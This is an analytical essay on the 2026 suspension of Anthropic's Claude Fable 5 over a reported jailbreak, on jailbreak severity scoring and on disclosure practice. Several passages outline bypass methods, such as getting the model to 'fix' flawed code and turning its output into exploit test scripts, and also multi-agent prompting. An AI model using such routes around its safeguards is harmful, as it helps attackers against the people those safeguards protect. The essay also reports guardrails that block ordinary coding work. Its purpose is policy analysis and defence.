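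Anthropic has partly answered this objection by opening Defense Access to small firms and to individuals with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes $35 million in credits set aside to help secure open-source software, though the company is starting with a small number of larger grants. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access. A talented newcomer has no record of reporting flaws, and will find it harder to build one while competing with people who have better tools. The US government also helps decide who gets the highest tier, which is a further problem for organisations outside the United States.

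A more basic objection is that the companies judge their own risks. OpenAI defined Critical, decided that Astra met the definition, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, all while competing with Anthropic for customers and investors. It released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An honest company could still be too optimistic under these conditions, because the people who assess the safeguards know how much a delay would cost.

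Companies can reply that outsiders test their models and that they sometimes hold back a valuable product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards. Outside testing helps, but testers depend on the company for access and time. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 while the UK AI Security Institute was still improving its attack. The promised testing is also voluntary, and as Anthropic describes it, the testers have no power to stop a release. Anthropic has argued that strong regulation should make such arrangements mandatory for every frontier developer.

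Restricting a model can also leave the public unaware of what it can do, so people can't prepare for it and voters can't form a view on it. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is the best counterexample, since the company disclosed a worrying result within a day, almost four weeks before the release. But that disclosure was voluntary, and disclosure also depends on a company knowing what its models have done. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and told the three affected organisations four days later, but some of the intrusions dated back to April.

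## When should a newly found jailbreak take a model offline?

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it within hours of learning about a jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had barred foreigners from using it. The government imposed the ban after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. People still disagree about whether that jailbreak was dangerous, and very few outsiders have read the researchers' report.

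### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity and chemistry. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relays a SecurityWeek report, describes the method as sophisticated prompting with several AI agents. Anthropic denied that the posted examples showed a real bypass of Fable 5's core safeguards.

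The Amazon report had much larger consequences. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

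The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 after his department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching the wrong people. For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while the public still couldn't use the safer Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*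 (2026) called this a fragile truce.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped create some of the first bug bounties. Anthropic gave her the report privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

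She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic calls it a bypass and says that in one case the model produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. The two accounts may describe the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic lists, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

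This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because we can't tell from known and planted flaws what would happen with harder code. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, so a request to repair the right program might have revealed a flaw that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement includes no results from harder code.

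### The government's case

The government has said little about its reasons. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon did not respond to S&P Global's request for comment.

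According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it applies to almost every model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, after the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. Withdrawing every model with a known jailbreak would leave few available, so to justify the order, officials also needed evidence that this jailbreak was unusually harmful.

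CAISI's view is known mainly through Anthropic, which says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified the order, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

Dozens of security practitioners, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’*. They argued that weaker models could reproduce the reported results, and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's tests cast doubt on the second argument, because Mythos 5 wrote Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The first argument could still be right, because a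 model can have a rare ability that a particular jailbreak doesn't unlock.

Most signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, and they had a professional interest in regaining access to the model. Still, most independent experts who spoke publicly opposed the order. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted but need a transparent process with consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

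The legal process drew separate criticism. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Kessler said these letters, unlike licence applications, don't require review by other departments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called Lutnick's action the first known use of export controls of its kind. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

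### The fix and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, a claim that isn't in Anthropic's announcement. A high block rate on one technique is weak evidence that the classifier will block reworded versions of it.

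However, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Resilient Cyber reports that the safeguards switched its author from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for recent research on jailbreaks.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model that won't repair flaws is less useful to defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but partly by making the model worse at the work she wanted to protect, so its result doesn't refute her. In a later article, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that they leave software flaws unrepaired.

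By September, Anthropic had loosened the restriction. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws, and the Amazon researchers had to bypass the safeguards to do something close to that. The public therefore lost a model for nearly three weeks over a use similar to one Anthropic allowed about two months after restoring the model.

### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. In response, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

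| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up experts or matches their work |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or easy to find |

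Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models.

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

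Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4J. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that it affected about 10% of all digital assets when researchers discovered it in late 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that December, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it. The level therefore falls to CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same.

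By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero or close to it on capability gain. A government that believed the technique could reveal flaws only Fable 5 can find would score it much higher, especially since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. The scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests to settle the disagreement.

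Because this scale measures severity against other tools, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe on it if a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though attackers as a whole have more power. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5, because attackers could use the rival's model instead, but it would be a poor way to track the danger to the public.

Adding the scores causes another problem. A jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis has the same total as one that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else:

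1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0.

The second jailbreak could let an expert do severe damage, while the first is a mild nuisance. Assessors can correct this by raising the second jailbreak's level, but then the result depends more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

### What software security has already learned

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS rates the flaw itself, so Log4Shell's score of 10, unlike a CJS level, doesn't fall when scanners are updated to detect it.

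CVSS seems to work poorly when applied directly to attacks on language models. According to PromptLayer's summary, a study by Bahar and Wazan scored 56 attacks with CVSS and similar systems and found that the scores barely varied. A developer can't use such similar scores to decide which attack to fix first. The security firm 0din had already proposed a dedicated scale for jailbreaks in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*.

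Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that severity scores alone are a bad guide to action. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also consider whether attackers are using a flaw and which systems it exposes, but the CJS axes leave out both. The same jailbreak could be trivial in a customer service chatbot and disastrous in an agent that controls a company's servers.

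Evidence of real attacks would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute. There was no known malicious cyber activity on the Fable and Mythos models up to August 2026. This evidence, which nobody had on 12 June, suggests that the Amazon jailbreak did little damage, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Critics also object to developers doing the scoring. AI Frontiers argues that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. It supports the CJS scale but proposes that an independent organisation apply it. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards, though its author helped found OWASP's competing scale for AI flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 doesn't resolve the objection, because it also comes from the industry.

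### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a serious software flaw can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such reports since 1988. The center contacts the affected companies and gives them a limited time to fix the flaw before the details become public, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

Jailbreak researchers have nothing as dependable. Gleave and Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, say that OpenAI and Anthropic have bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but make participants sign broad secrecy agreements. Anthropic's agreement requires participants to get its consent before discussing a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address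 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks.

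A jailbreak often works on several models, so it is important to be able to warn other companies. A CERT/CC note describes one that affected chatbots from eight companies, although the note rates such jailbreaks as low severity on their own. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it will help only if AI companies respond to the reports.

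Secrecy can also make a jailbreak claim impossible to assess. Pliny claimed a universal jailbreak in July 2026 but withheld the technique. Withholding it keeps it from criminals, and a technique known only to a trusted reporter would score zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. But without a demonstration, nobody else can verify the jailbreak or score its capability gain and breadth.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch

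A software flaw like Log4Shell is a mistake in particular lines of code, and it no longer works against a company that has installed Log4j version 2.17.1 or later. A jailbreak has no equivalent line to correct. Retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did, makes the technique less reliable but can't rule out every variation. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt.

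Publishing the details of a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing those of a software flaw, because the prompt may be the entire attack, while a software flaw often takes skill to exploit. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore suggest that researchers keep full prompts secret but describe their work in general terms after a fix.

Developers of hosted models have one advantage over software companies. Anthropic can update its classifier for every Fable 5 user at once, while thousands of organisations had to find and replace their own copies of Log4J. Developers of hosted models can therefore usually make a quick partial fix without taking the model offline.

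### Weighing a suspension

Let *q* be the chance that a reported jailbreak is serious, *h* the daily harm it would add if so, and *v* the model's daily value to legitimate users. Suspending the model is worthwhile while

*q* × *h* > *v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 1 and *h* is 100. If there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious, the expected harm is 5 a day, which is more than *v*, so the model should go offline. If testing cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to 0.5, which is less than *v*, and the model should go back online. A short suspension can therefore be reasonable even when the jailbreak later turns out to be harmless.

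The government could defend a few days' suspension in June on these grounds if it thought the possible harm was large enough. The full 19 days are harder to defend, because Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked this fairly quickly. The suspension also affected more people than necessary, including those who used Fable 5 for translation or tax questions. Anthropic might instead have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, if the order had allowed it.

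Suspending a model makes most sense when a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, works across many tasks, and has no quick partial fix. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, but it has not promised to withdraw the model. The government has no published threshold either, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate with voluntary testing before release.
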